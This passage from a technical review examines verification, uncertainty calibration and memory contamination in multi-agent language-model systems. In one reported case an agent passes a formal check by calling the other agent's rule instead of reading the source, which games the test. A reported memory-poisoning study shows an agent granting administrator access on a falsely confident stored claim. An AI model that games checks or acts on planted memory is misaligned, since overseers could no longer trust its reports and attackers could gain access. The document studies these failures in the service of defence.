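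The same problem affects studies that use a model to score the results. In *Hallucination Mitigation with Agentic AI, Nested Learning, and AI Sustainability*, Gosmar and Dahl (2026) built a chain of one writer and two reviewers, and had a fourth agent score the output. All four ran on Llama 3.1. They told the writer to answer with full confidence and avoid disclaimers, then gave the chain 310 prompts, 93 of which asked about invented things such as a treaty.

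Three people labelled the final answers to those 93 prompts. According to their labels, ten answers still presented the invented item as real after two reviews. The Llama scorer's ratings had a correlation of −0.477 with the human labels, while judges from other families reached −0.772, where −1 would be perfect agreement. The other judges were also newer models, so their advantage may not come only from independence. The three people agreed with one another less than researchers normally require, which limits how precisely any judge can be assessed.

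The measure of how clearly an answer put its claims in context accounted for 83.5% of the improvement in scores, while the measure closest to unsupported content stayed flat. Almost all of the gain (97.7%) came from the first review, so the second reviewer required an extra model call but corrected very little.

By contrast, Ferreira and colleagues scored biographies with three judges that took no part in the debates. One judge was an earlier-generation model from the same company as two of the debating models. On this task, 55.6% of the claims produced by debate were correct, compared with 64.6% of those in nine separately written biographies. This comparison is looser than the others because the second figure pools nine texts, while the debating agents had read one another's.

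### Two readings of the same text

When two agents read the same document separately and reach the same result, their agreement seems to be strong evidence that they read it correctly. Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, tested how often this happens with the entry criteria of clinical trials, such as age limits and blood values. The experiment used Dafny, a programming language with a tool that can prove that a program meets a formal specification. It had four steps:

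1. A "specifier" agent read the criteria and listed the numerical conditions, which the software turned into a formal specification.
2. An "implementer" agent read the same criteria and made its own list.
3. The implementer wrote a program from its own list. It saw the names of the specifier's variables but none of the specifier's numbers.
4. Dafny tested whether the program always gave the same result as the specification.

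If the text admits patients "over 18", for example, one agent might write "age > 18" and the other "age ≥ 18". Dafny would then reject the program because the two conditions give different results for an 18-year-old.

With GPT-4.1-mini in both roles, the two readings agreed in 54 of the 91 documents that could be compared (59.3%). They contradicted each other in 26.4%, and in 14.3% one agent found conditions that the other missed. The specifier was told to read the text literally, while the implementer was told to read for clinical intent, including limits that the text only implied. Some of the disagreement probably comes from this difference, so the combined 41% does not measure how often the model disagrees with itself when it repeats a task.

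The results depended strongly on which model had which role:

| Specifier | Implementer | Readings agreed | One had gaps | Readings contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 59.3% | 14.3% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4.1-mini | 53.0% | 27.7% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | 14.3% | 61.5% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | GPT-5.4-mini | 34.4% | 22.9% | 42.7% |

When GPT-4.1-nano, the weaker of the two GPT-4.1 models, was the implementer, it found on average only 44% of the variables the specifier had listed, so most of its programs lacked some conditions. The newest pair contradicted each other most often, so greater capability did not make the readings more similar.

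In an earlier version of the experiment, both agents started from the same list of extracted facts instead of the text, and the programs passed on the first attempt for 50 of 52 documents. A mistake in the list would also have passed, because both agents would have copied it. The analyst and the writer in the running example have the same problem because both start from a note that contains the 14% figure. A proof that their calculations match would be valid but useless for checking that figure. In one later case, the implementer passed the test by having its program call the specifier's rule, which made the two results identical without a second reading of the text.

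A passed test therefore shows only that a program matches a specification, and both could still misrepresent the text. Maji had no human reading of the documents for comparison, so the experiment cannot show how many of the 54 agreed readings were correct, which agent was right when they differed, or what the catch and false-alarm rates were. A team that used disagreement as a flag would have to review about four in ten documents, even with one model in both roles.

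### Giving the checker something new to examine

A checker that sees only a claim can compare it only with what it learned in training, and this kind of self-review stopped few false claims in Xie and colleagues' attack tests. Access to the evidence helps, but the checker may not use it to test the claim.

The medical study shows the difference because every verifier was given the image. When Jin and colleagues replaced the image with a similar one, the verifiers still accepted 66.4% of the wrong answers they had accepted before, and 70.4% of the right ones. Many verdicts therefore did not depend on the details that differed between the two images. When the models answered again without seeing the proposed answer, they still made the same error or a compatible one in 79.0% of cases.

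*SVSR* (2026) found that models similarly leaned strongly towards confirming answers when they checked them by solving the problem again. Asking the model to assume the answer was correct and look for a contradiction gave more balanced verdicts, but lower accuracy overall.

Jin and colleagues then built a check called MirageCheck, which looks for one observation that could prove the answer wrong. It uses the same model throughout and applies only to answers that the model has already accepted:

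1. The model answers the question again without seeing the first answer. It then turns the difference between the two answers into a neutral question about a visible detail.
2. A fresh run of the model looks at the image and answers only that question, without seeing either of the competing answers.
3. Another step decides which answer the recorded observation supports. The software withdraws the acceptance unless the observation supports the original answer.

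In the running example, the first step would produce two conflicting figures, 14% and 4%, if the second reading was correct. The next run would open the filing and copy out the growth figure without access to either agent's claim. If the second reading also gave 14%, there would be no disagreement to check.

The paper reports the number of wrong answers each method accepted and each method's "balanced accuracy", which is the average of the catch rate and the share of right answers accepted. The false-alarm rate can be calculated from these two reported numbers. The table gives the catch rate and the false-alarm rate, averaged over the five sets of questions.

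| Method | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier sees the image and the answer | 27% | 16% |
| Model solves the question again, answer hidden | 10% | 5% |
| Verifier describes the image before seeing the answer | 41% | 26% |
| MirageCheck | 60% | 38% |

(The catch rate in the first row is slightly below the 29% given in the paper's text.) MirageCheck catches more than twice as many wrong answers as plain verification, but it also rejects more than twice as many right ones. The trade-off is still worthwhile on these questions, which the models answered correctly only 41% of the time. At the table's average rates, about 45% of the answers that pass plain verification would be right, and 52% of those that pass MirageCheck. If most of a team's claims are true, rejecting 38% of the true ones would usually be too great a loss. MirageCheck also needs several more model calls for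 each accepted answer.

The researchers also used the verdicts as feedback over five rounds of self-correction. With plain verification, average accuracy fell from 41.20% to 38.58%. MirageCheck prevented this loss but barely improved accuracy, which ended at 41.27%. Among runs that started with a wrong answer, plain verification accepted a wrong answer at some point in 87.67%, compared with 42.72% for MirageCheck.

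MirageCheck gives the checker a better question about the same image, but no new source of information. A second source can provide information that neither agent has. Similarly, according to Ferreira and colleagues, research on debate has had its clearest successes when some participants have information that others lack.

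## Measurements of how well agents report uncertainty

Opening a source or rerunning a calculation for every claim takes a lot of work. If agents reported how sure they were, a team could check only the doubtful claims. This works only if agents are less sure of their false claims than of their true ones.

### Ways to obtain an uncertainty report

The simplest report of uncertainty is stated confidence, a probability that the agent gives with its answer when prompted. Software can also average the probabilities that the model assigned to each token in the answer. However, token probabilities partly reflect wording. For example, a model may split probability between "rose" and "grew" even when it assigns nearly all of it to a single figure.

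Semantic entropy avoids this problem by measuring disagreement in meaning. The software asks the same question several times and puts answers that mean the same thing into one group, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". If a share pₘ of the answers falls into group m, the entropy is

H = −Σₘ pₘ log₂ pₘ

One way to measure an agent's uncertainty is to ask it the same question several times and compute the entropy of its answers. Ten answers of "14%" give an entropy of 0 bits, while seven of "14%" and three of "4%" give 0.88 bits. The method is harder to apply to whole runs. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) points out that sampling many runs takes a lot of compute and that two actions are equivalent only if they have the same consequences for the task.

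A system can use its confidence score to decide whether to answer or abstain. Under a rule Chow published in 1970, it should answer only when its probability of being right is at least 1 − λ, if abstaining is λ times as bad as a wrong answer. With λ at 0.2, the cut-off is 80%. For an agent, the right cut-off changes during a run because some mistakes, such as emailing the wrong person, are harder to undo than others, such as opening the wrong file.

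Researchers developed these measurements for single answers. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that large models were roughly calibrated on multiple-choice questions. However, further training on human preferences can make models overconfident.

### Calibration and discrimination

An agent is calibrated if its claims are true as often as its confidence implies, so that 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are true. To measure the calibration error, researchers sort n claims into bins by confidence and compute

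calibration error = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |share true in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

Discrimination is the ability to give true claims higher scores than false ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Suppose three agents each make the same 100 claims, of which 80 are true, and an admission gate flags every claim with confidence below 50%.

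| Agent | Confidence | Calibration error | AUROC | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 80% on every claim | 0 | 0.50 | 0% | 0% |
| Informative | 90% on 80 claims (72 true), 40% on 20 claims (8 true) | 0 | 0.75 | 60% | 10% |
| Overconfident | 99% on the same 80 claims, 90% on the same 20 | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0% | 0% |

The constant agent is perfectly calibrated but useless to the gate, since any cut-off flags either all of its claims or none. The overconfident agent is badly calibrated, but raising its cut-off to 95% would produce the same flags as the informative agent's scores. Recalibration uses labelled past claims to map each stated score to an observed frequency. This could correct the overconfident agent's numbers but would not help the constant agent, because recalibration cannot separate claims that have the same score.

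### Agents that use tools

*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) tested agents that solve tasks by writing and running code, on eight benchmarks and with six models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1. The paper's calibrator summarises the token probabilities of a whole run in up to 48 numbers, including measures of how confidence changes between steps. A logistic regression trained on labelled runs turns these numbers into a probability of success.

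The table compares it with stated confidence on short factual questions (SimpleQA), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and the very hard questions of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). Because AUROC covers all cut-offs, the last column estimates the share of wrong answers that score below a single cut-off, one that also flags 10% of the right answers. This estimate assumes that the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width.

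| Benchmark | Method | Calibration error | AUROC | Estimated catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Stated confidence | 0.121 | 0.655 | 24% |
| SimpleQA | Trained calibrator | 0.068 | 0.752 | 37% |
| GPQA | Stated confidence | 0.454 | 0.593 | 17% |
| GPQA | Trained calibrator | 0.102 | 0.706 | 30% |
| HLE | Stated confidence | 0.656 | 0.614 | 19% |
| HLE | Trained calibrator | 0.031 | 0.644 | 22% |

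On HLE, the calibrator reduced calibration error by 95% but hardly improved discrimination between right and wrong answers, so a gate using its probabilities would still miss most of the wrong ones. The labels are somewhat noisy because a Gemini model judged the answers, and it agreed with human experts on 90% to 95% of a sample.

The effect of tools on confidence may depend on the tool. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, measured how confident Qwen2.5-3B was on questions it got wrong both with and without tools. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, average confidence in wrong answers rose from 86% without tools to 97% after training with web search. On competition maths from 2024, it fell from 97% without tools to a still high 87% after training with a code interpreter. Xuan and colleagues attribute the contrast to noisy search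 results and to the definite feedback from running code. The two tests also covered different subjects, so the comparison does not isolate the tool's effect.

They also trained search agents to report confidence more accurately. Correct answers received a bonus and wrong answers a penalty, both of which grew with the stated confidence. If the two have equal weight, an agent gets the highest reward on average by stating its true probability of being right. Training reduced calibration error by up to 68% and raised AUROC by up to 17% relative to the baselines.

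### Confidence during long runs

Lin, Lan and colleagues asked agents at every step how likely they were to complete the task. The tasks were 300 HotpotQA questions and chores in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent has up to 50 steps to do something like find an object and put it somewhere. The baseline predicted success from the step number alone. Each cell gives the calibration error, then AUROC.

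| Task and model | Stated confidence | After recalibration | Step number alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.125; 0.591 | 0.028; 0.588 | 0.046; 0.562 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.209; 0.533 | 0.008; 0.549 | 0.021; 0.755 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.650; 0.293 | below 0.001; 0.498 | 0.009; 0.768 |

After recalibration, Llama was an actual example of the constant agent, with almost no calibration error and no ability to tell successful runs from failing ones. Its original AUROC was 0.293, which is worse than guessing. The score is probably low partly because the measure pools all steps, and Llama stated higher confidence late in the run, when most of the remaining runs were failing. Successful runs tend to finish early, which is also why the step number predicts the outcome well.

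A single average also hides changes during a run. On ALFWorld, Qwen's forecast was 12 points too low over the first ten steps and 42 points too high over the last ten. A stronger model can also be worse calibrated. On HotpotQA, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 71.7% of the questions correctly, against 65.7% for Qwen2.5-32B, but its calibration error was twice as large, at 0.248.

The ALFWorld experiments also measured how confident agents were when they made their first error. A step counted as an error if it lengthened the shortest remaining route to the goal, as computed by a planning program. The two models' average confidence in their first wrong action was 86% and 84%, so flagging only actions below 80% confidence would have missed many of these errors. The agents later regained the lost progress in about 60% of the affected runs. However, they completed the task in 10% or fewer because the detour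 had used up too many steps, so a warning has to come early to be useful.

An agent may also fail to act on a useful signal of uncertainty. Lin, Lan and colleagues describe a benchmark by Yeke and colleagues (2026) in which robotic agents went ahead despite uncertainty about what they saw or could physically do.

### Hedges in messages between agents

Agents often express doubt in words, and the next agent may leave those words out. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed a news article through 100 chains of 100 calls each to Gemini 3.0 Flash. Each call received only the previous message and an instruction to share its important parts with the next agent. Hedges had a half-life of one step, while the place name always survived and the sum of money usually did. Statements often remained after their hedges were gone. However, the article contained only two hedges,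 and asking for the "important parts" encourages a model to drop hedges.

In a second experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara used ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very hedged to extremely assertive, and scored their assertiveness from 0 to 10. After 100 steps, all ten had moved close to 4.4. Hedged texts became more assertive by up to 1.8 points, and assertive ones became less so by up to 2.6, so repeated relaying does not always inflate confidence. The more serious problem is that the variance between versions fell by 98.5%, so a reader at the end could barely tell a speculation from a supposed certainty. Most agent teams pass a claim on far fewer than 100 times, but the one-step half-life suggests that some of the damage happens immediately.

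Other kinds of summary can also lose information about uncertainty. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that compressing video transcripts tended to remove conversational hedges, although the effect varied with the input design. In *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* (2025), a chain of agents interviewed an author, extracted the content and answered readers' questions. The chain presented facts, inferences and uncertain claims with equal confidence because its format did not adequately distinguish them. Cao and Dou's experiment with structured records shows that a dedicated field can preserve a support label better than prose does.

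Removing a hedge from a statement can change what the next agent does. In *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), software that extracts facts for an agent's memory turned casual, hedged remarks into confident statements. The agent granted access when its memory contained a confidently worded false statement that the user was an administrator. The result was the same whether the statement had no source, a named source or a forged official one.

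Agents may pass on a numerical confidence score where they would drop a verbal hedge, but *LProp* (2026) points out that a score alone does not convey the alternatives behind it. If the search agent in the running example passes on "14%, 60% sure", the analyst doesn't learn that the other candidate is 4%, and so cannot recognise later evidence that would decide between the two.

### Confidence after agents read one another

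Even before agents interact, their stated confidence is often a weak guide to whether their answers are right. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), which covers 24,500 pairings of an agent with an academic question, average confidence before debate was 99.5% for right answers and 97.2% for the quarter of answers that were wrong.

Debate can make confidence an even less reliable sign that an answer is right. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compared debate with agents that revised their answers alone. On hard arithmetic problems, Llama agents with right answers were 9.3 points more confident than those with wrong answers after revising alone, but the gap was 7.4 points after debate. Ministral agents reported an average confidence of 98.1% after debate but were right only 14.4% of the time. In more than half of the Qwen and Ministral teams, every agent gave exactly the same confidence, so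 weighting their votes by confidence would have no effect.

Agents also become more confident when they agree. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models debated questions about cause and effect, and their confidence in the answer they both accepted rose sharply. Models persuaded by their opponent usually became more confident, and models that defended their answer did not become less confident. Some of the increase was justified, since debate corrected 577 wrong answers that the first speaker had given with more than 90% confidence. But the agents exchanged arguments as well as answers, so these results do not measure the effect of agreement alone. A direct test would show an agent only the others' verdicts and randomly vary how many agree.

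*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) assumes that agents may ignore or misuse one another's confidence scores even when the scores are calibrated, so it trains agents to report their own confidence and respond to that of others.

### Three steps at 90%

Suppose the search agent, the analyst and the writer are each right in 90% of runs, and the report is right only if all three are. The result depends on whether they fail in the same runs:

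| Pattern of errors | Probability that the report is right |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.9³ = 72.9% |
| All three fail in the same runs | 90% |
| Shared in half of the runs, independent in the rest | about 81% |
| No two ever fail in the same run | 70% |

Shared errors make voting among agents less useful, but they make a chain of agents more reliable because the same number of mistakes affects fewer runs. They also make mistakes harder to notice, since later agents are wrong whenever earlier ones are.

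"90% reliable" can also mean that each agent is right 90% of the time when every earlier step was right. The probability that all three agents are right is then exactly 72.9%, whatever the pattern of errors, because it is the product of these conditional probabilities. Tests that give each agent correct inputs come closer to measuring this conditional reliability.

Multiplying the agents' stated confidence adds another error. If three agents each claim 97%, the product is 91%, which is too high for every row of the table. Lin, Lan and colleagues measured this with chains of four unrelated questions, and found that calibration errors of 0.16 to 0.20 for single steps grew to between 0.36 and 0.53 for whole chains. In the one condition with measurable dependence between errors, overconfidence shifted the estimate by 0.468 and dependence by only 0.048. Dependence mattered more on ALFWorld, where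 each action affects the next. Multiplying Qwen's actual success rates for each step gave an estimate that 49% of runs would be free of errors after 20 steps, but the actual share was 62%.

Other methods replace the simple product:

- *SAUP* (2024) calculates an uncertainty for each step from token probabilities, multiplies it by a weight for the step's importance and combines the results. It does not need independent errors, but its output is a risk score and not a probability of success.
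- UProp, as *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) explains, separates the uncertainty that arises at a step from the uncertainty it inherits. Each term takes the earlier steps into account, so the method does not assume independence, but it has to sample alternative paths.
- A Bayesian network by Donaldson and colleagues (2026) links the planner, evaluator and generator of a search system and estimates which of them failed. It assumes that the network contains the right dependencies.
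- A Markov model by Tran-Truong and Le (2026) describes a run as moves between a few states. It assumes that the next move depends only on the current state.

A team can also set an upper limit on a chain's failure rate without assuming anything about how failures at different steps are related. If each of three steps fails at most 5% of the time, the chain fails at most 15% of the time.

When several agents accept the same claim, the strength of that evidence depends on whether they judged it independently. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and three agents that are each right 90% of the time accept it. The odds in its favour are 729 to 1 (9 × 9 × 9) if they judged independently, but only 9 to 1 if two of them copied the third. A method by Huang and colleagues (2026) tries to tell these cases apart by removing messages between agents and testing whether their votes change.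 *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) combines two agents' confidence scores from before and after a debate. The earlier scores are useful because neither agent has yet read the other's answer.

### Consistent falsehoods

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary, so it misses errors that the model repeats consistently. Suppose the filing's table has an ambiguous layout that leads the search agent to read the neighbouring 14% every time. Ten readings then give an entropy of 0, the same as for a fact the model knows perfectly. More readings would not help, and a different model would help only if it did not make the same error.

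A mistake that varies between attempts can become consistent once one agent saves it for another to use. Suppose the search agent reads 14% in seven of ten attempts and 4% in the other three. Its entropy is 0.88, which the gate can use as a warning. Once the search agent saves "revenue grew 14%", the analyst finds the same figure every time it reads the note, so the analyst's entropy is close to 0. The team therefore has to measure disagreement between the search agent's attempts while it is reading the filing, and store the result with the note, including the 4% reading.

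## Experiments on memory corrupted without an attacker

*Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* accompanies its model of a growing memory with experiments in which an agent answers a question from its stored notes 150 times and saves each answer as a new note. There is no attacker, and every false note added after the start is a mistaken answer from the agent itself.

### An agent that reads its own answers

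The researchers invented companies, such as Baldrix Holdings, and gave each one a figure, such as 68.91 million, so no model can know the right value from training. The false version of each figure differs from the true one in a single digit, which makes it plausible. The store starts with ten notes, nine of them false in the main setup, and the software never deletes any. At each step, the software draws eight notes at random and gives them to the model with the question an ordinary user would ask and no warning that notes may be wrong.

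Five open models with 8 to 27 billion parameters first ran on three invented topics each, then on 44 new ones. The paper counts a run as captured if at least half the store is false at the end.

| Runs | At most 31% false at the end | In between | At least 51% false at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 15 | 8 | 0 | 7 |
| Next 220 | 39 | 8 | 173 |

Captured stores were 95% false on average, and most were almost wholly false. The average across all 220 later runs was 79% false, but only 8% of those runs ended within ten points of it. The near-even split in the first 15 runs came from having only three topics. In the larger sample, 79% of runs ended captured, with rates by model ranging from 68% for Gemma 3 27B to 100% for Qwen3 8B.

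The logs of two Gemma runs show how early runs can diverge. In both, seven of the first eight notes were false. In one run the model gave the true figure anyway and went on to give it in 148 of the 150 steps, while in the other it repeated the false figure and never gave the true one. In 12 of the first 15 runs, whether the share of false notes had risen or fallen after two steps predicted the outcome. The paper does not explain why the outcome depends so much on the first steps.

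A store can end up mostly false without starting that way. With Gemma, 50% of runs ended captured when one of the ten starting notes was false, 70% when three were, and 75% when five were, with 20 runs for each starting mix.

Of the two larger models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended captured in all 20 of its runs and GPT-4o in 14 of 20. The researchers had expected larger models to do better and predicted, before the test, that fewer than half of their runs would end captured. Neither model is among the newest, and two are too few to establish a trend with size, but the result shows that the problem is not limited to small models.

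When 90% of the notes in a memory store were false, four models gave the true figure in 13% to 23% of single attempts. When the software drew a fresh set of notes eight times for each question, the models gave the true figure at least once for 63% to 75% of the questions. A team could therefore treat disagreement between draws as a sign that something is wrong, but it would not show which answer is right, and it would become less common as true notes became rarer.

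### Real facts and other ways to retrieve

A model has no prior knowledge of invented companies to check the notes against. To see how much this matters, the researchers repeated the experiment with 36 places and their capitals from the public database Wikidata, and planted a different real capital as the false answer. They first asked each model the question ten times with an empty store to measure how well it knew the correct answer.

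When every retrieved note was false, the models repeated the falsehood 71% of the time for the third of facts they knew least well and 41% of the time for the third they knew best. On invented topics the rate was 100%, compared with 70% for the least-known real facts. Tests on invented topics therefore overstate how readily models copy a false note, although the models still did so in four out of ten cases for well-known capitals.

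The paper also predicted whether the false share would rise or fall in each run by checking whether the model's rate of copying false notes was above one in eight. The predicted direction was correct in 353 of 360 runs with real facts, but this figure does not measure how many stores ended mostly false. The prediction is also easier than it sounds, because the paper's general method takes the copying rate from the same runs whose direction it predicts.

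The retrieval rule has a much larger effect. Most real stores return the notes most similar to the query, not a random draw. With similarity search, the share of captured runs changed as follows:

| Start of the run | Random draw | Similarity search |
|---|---|---|
| One false note in ten | 53% | 3% |
| Nine false notes in ten | 93% | 100% |

The agent asked the same question every time, so similarity search kept returning the same notes. In one check, it returned the same eight notes on 59 consecutive steps. As a result, a store that starts mostly true tends to stay that way, and one that starts mostly false has almost no chance of recovering. None of the three ranking methods tested, including two that compare words or characters, reliably ranked true notes above false ones, because the query contains the question and the error is in the answer. In the running example, a search for "revenue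 growth" matches a note with 14% just as well as one with 4%.

The capture rates from random draws therefore do not apply to an ordinary deployed store. The study also did not include a second agent, which might have corrected the first or copied it. Its store never removes old entries, whereas the paper cites work by Yang and colleagues (2026) on stores that replace them, in which the share of wrong entries settles at a steady level instead of moving to an extreme. The study is a preprint, and outsiders cannot yet check its data or advance predictions because its authors are keeping both private until a journal or conference accepts the paper.

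### Verified entries, early and late

One remedy is to add verified entries. The researchers gave the agent 5, 15 or 45 true entries over the 150 steps, placing them all at the start, at even intervals or all at the end. Without any verified entries, 47% of runs ended captured.

| Verified entries | All at the start | Evenly spaced | All at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 27% | 40% |
| 15 | 20% | 33% | 40% |
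| 45 | 7% | 20% | 47% |

Five entries at the start worked better than 45 at the end, which had no effect. This result also matches the dilution formula, in which a true entry has more weight when the store is small.

The percentages are imprecise. Each comes from 15 runs, so a single run shifts it by almost seven points. Runs on the same topic also tend to end alike, so the 15 runs amount to about four independent observations. The researchers had set a threshold of 33 points for the benefit of placing 15 entries early, and the measured benefit was 27. The 47% baseline comes from the same three topics, whereas the identical setup on 44 topics gave 79%.

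The ordering is better supported. It held in all five models with 15 entries, and again in a much larger test with 220 runs per schedule. In that test, the false share was 59% of its possible maximum when the 45 verified entries came first, 67% when they were evenly spaced and 77% when they came last. For the team in the running example, this favours checking the first notes taken from the filing over auditing the store at the end of the project.

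### A gate that trusts the majority

The paper's admission gate saves an answer only if the answer agrees with the majority of the eight notes just retrieved. The gate helped or made no difference in all five models when one note in ten was false at the start, but it harmed or made no difference in all five when nine in ten were false. In a further test on seven new topics, the memory stores of three models ended 73%, 75% and 93% false on average without the gate, and all three ended 99.4% false with it.

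The rule itself causes the harm. If a store has only one true note, a draw of eight contains at most one, so the majority is always false. The gate then rejects every correct answer, and the store can never gain a second true note. By the same arithmetic, a store with a single false note can never admit another copy of it. Agreement among five models therefore adds little, since the rule would have produced the same result with any model. The paper describes the gate as weaker than any in real use and does not extend the result to better ones.

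They also replaced one of the eight retrieved notes with the agent's own previous answer. This helped or made no difference in four of five models when the store started mostly true. When it started mostly false, four models showed no clear change and one did worse.

### Marks that show where an entry came from

A model can use provenance labels to discount some notes. The researchers labelled each note with its origin and predicted that this would reduce contamination in stores that started mostly false. The prediction held in only two of the five models, or three when they compared the results with the larger baseline. With the labels, one model's rate of repeating false notes fell from 80% to 22%, while another's rose from 31% to 58%.

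According to the paper, a label changes the outcome only if it correlates with truth. A label showing a note's origin does not do so in this store, because the agent's own notes are right about as often as the notes it read before writing them. In the running example, the label "written by the search agent" would appear on the false growth figure and on every correct figure the agent copied from the same filing. A label such as "checked against the filing" would distinguish the false figure from the correct ones, if the check was right.

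The researchers tested this explanation with marks that tracked the truth, marks that misled, and scrambled marks that carried no information. In all five models, contamination was lowest with the truthful marks and highest with the misleading ones. They concluded that contamination falls steadily as marks become more truthful, but withdrew the claim after testing two intermediate levels to confirm it. None of the five models showed a steady fall, and all had more contamination with scrambled marks than with partly misleading ones.

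Results with scrambled marks were closer to those with misleading marks than to those with truthful ones, which is also evidence against the simpler claim that marks matter only when they correlate with truth. According to the paper, an uninformative mark is not neutral, because the model has to make a judgement that the mark cannot support.

### Gates that check the source

*ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026) reports much better results with a gate that compares a new fact with supporting text. The gate prompts a language model five times to rate, from 0 to 1, how strongly the text supports the fact, and admits the fact if the average rating is at least 0.7. It would compare the search agent's note with the filing rather than with the other notes.

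The tests of the gate used three sets of facts. MemContam uses short model-written texts that state their facts plainly. LoCoMo-Contam uses 50 facts from long conversations, and MSC-Contam uses 41 personal details from shorter ones. Each true fact is paired with a false one, usually made by changing one detail, so half of all candidates are false. The catch and false-alarm rates below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

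| Test | Model in the gate | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | False share of admitted facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemContam | Qwen2.5-32B | 99% | 0% | 1.2% |
| MemContam | Llama-3.3-70B | over 99% | 0% | 0.2% |
| LoCoMo-Contam | Qwen2.5-32B | 70% | 42% | 34.1% |
| LoCoMo-Contam | Llama-3.3-70B | 84% | 32% | 19.0% |
| MSC-Contam | Qwen2.5-32B | 46% | 7% | 36.7% |
| MSC-Contam | Llama-3.3-70B | 56% | 7% | 32.1% |

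Zhang and Li treat the MemContam results as an upper limit, partly because a Qwen model wrote the texts that the gate judged. The gate rejects many true facts in the long conversations because its prompt requires explicit support, while speakers often imply a fact or spread it over many turns. If only 10% of candidates were false, a gate with Qwen's rates on LoCoMo-Contam would reduce the false share to about 5% of accepted candidates, but would also reject 378 of every 900 true facts.

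Asking for ten ratings instead of one hardly helped on MemContam, raising the share of admitted facts that were true by at most 1.3 percentage points with any of the four models tested.

The gate succeeded under conditions very different from those in which the majority gate failed. On MemContam, it had access to the original text. In the conversation tests, the researchers put the correct version of every test fact into memory after the agent had processed the whole conversation. The gate drew its evidence from that memory, so it compared each candidate with a store that already held the right answer. Because those facts were in memory regardless of the gate's decisions, the tests could not show whether the gate improved the agent's later answers, and the scores barely changed. On MemContam, where the correct facts were not added this way, the score for later answers rose from 0.47 to 0.84.

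Neither study tested ConsistencyGate on a store that an agent had already filled with its own mistakes. If the gate took its evidence from such a store, it could reject a correction for the same reason the majority gate does. Zhang and Li recommend it mainly for facts taken from documents or tool outputs, where the source stays available and the agent did not write it. They also warn that the gate may accept plausible falsehoods if judging them requires knowledge the source lacks.

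Other gates use different criteria. According to *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, A-MAC scores a candidate memory on five factors: future usefulness, factual confidence, novelty, recency and content type. Zhang and Li object that usefulness and novelty cannot expose an error, since a wrong graduation year is as relevant and as new as the right one. MemGuard sorts memories by function and keeps the types separate in storage and retrieval. The majority gate's designers expect this separation to work better than their own rule, because it changes which entries a new one must agree with.

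### Access, ancestry and contradictions in a live service

Some memory entries are true when an agent writes them and become false later. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* cites the STALE test by Chao and colleagues (2026), in which the best models scored about 55% at noticing that a memory was no longer valid. A shared store can try to handle this in software by recording who wrote each entry, when, and which entry it replaced.

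*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* tested such tracking in MemClaw, a commercial memory service. The company that makes MemClaw co-wrote the study, though the paper reports several unflattering results. The study did not compare MemClaw with any competing system. A test program wrote entries from templates and then checked what the service did with them.

| Probe | What the program did | Result |
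|---|---|---|
| Access | 24 agents in four teams searched for eight restricted entries | the search returned 72 of 164 entries it should have hidden, and missed 4 of 28 it should have shown |
| Propagation | three teammates and two outsiders searched for 40 new facts | teammates found the fact in 117 of 120 searches, outsiders in 0 of 80 |
| Ancestry | the program traced 50 chains of four linked entries | all 50 were complete, with the right writers |
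| Contradiction | the program wrote 200 pairs of conflicting entries | the newer entry replaced the older in all 90 pairs where the service accepted both |

The access probe also exposed a fault outside search. An agent that knew an entry's identifier could open the entry even if it belonged to another team, because the software checked only that the agent and the entry belonged to the same customer. The company fixed this the next day, and the service blocked all 36 forbidden attempts in a retest that did not cover search. The two probes' search results are hard to reconcile, since outsiders saw nothing in the propagation probe but often saw restricted entries in the access probe.

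In a separate timing test, each of eight new facts appeared in the first search after the service saved it. The median delay was 0.83 seconds, and a false fact would reach teammates just as fast.

In the ancestry probe, the test program declared which entry each new one came from. The perfect score means the service stored and returned these declarations intact. If an agent named the wrong parent, the chain would look just as complete. None of the four probes compared an entry with an outside source, so the note "revenue grew 14%" could pass all four. It has the right permissions, a known writer and a correct link to the filing, and the analyst can find it within a second.

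The contradiction probe comes closest to testing content. MemClaw can store a fact as a subject, a property and a value, such as a billing service, its region and the region's name. If the property can have only one value at a time, it looks for an older entry with a different value and marks that entry as outdated. This took about six seconds, and no search in the probe returned two active versions of the same fact.

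However, the service rejected 206 of the 400 entries before the contradiction check could run. A duplicate filter examines each entry first, and two contradictory statements often have nearly identical wording. The filter could therefore reject "revenue grew 4%" as a copy of "revenue grew 14%", leaving only the false note in the store. Repetitive wording in the test caused some of the rejections, and the researchers could not separate these from the real conflicts. They propose running the contradiction check first when an entry has a structured value, or making the filter more lenient for such entries.

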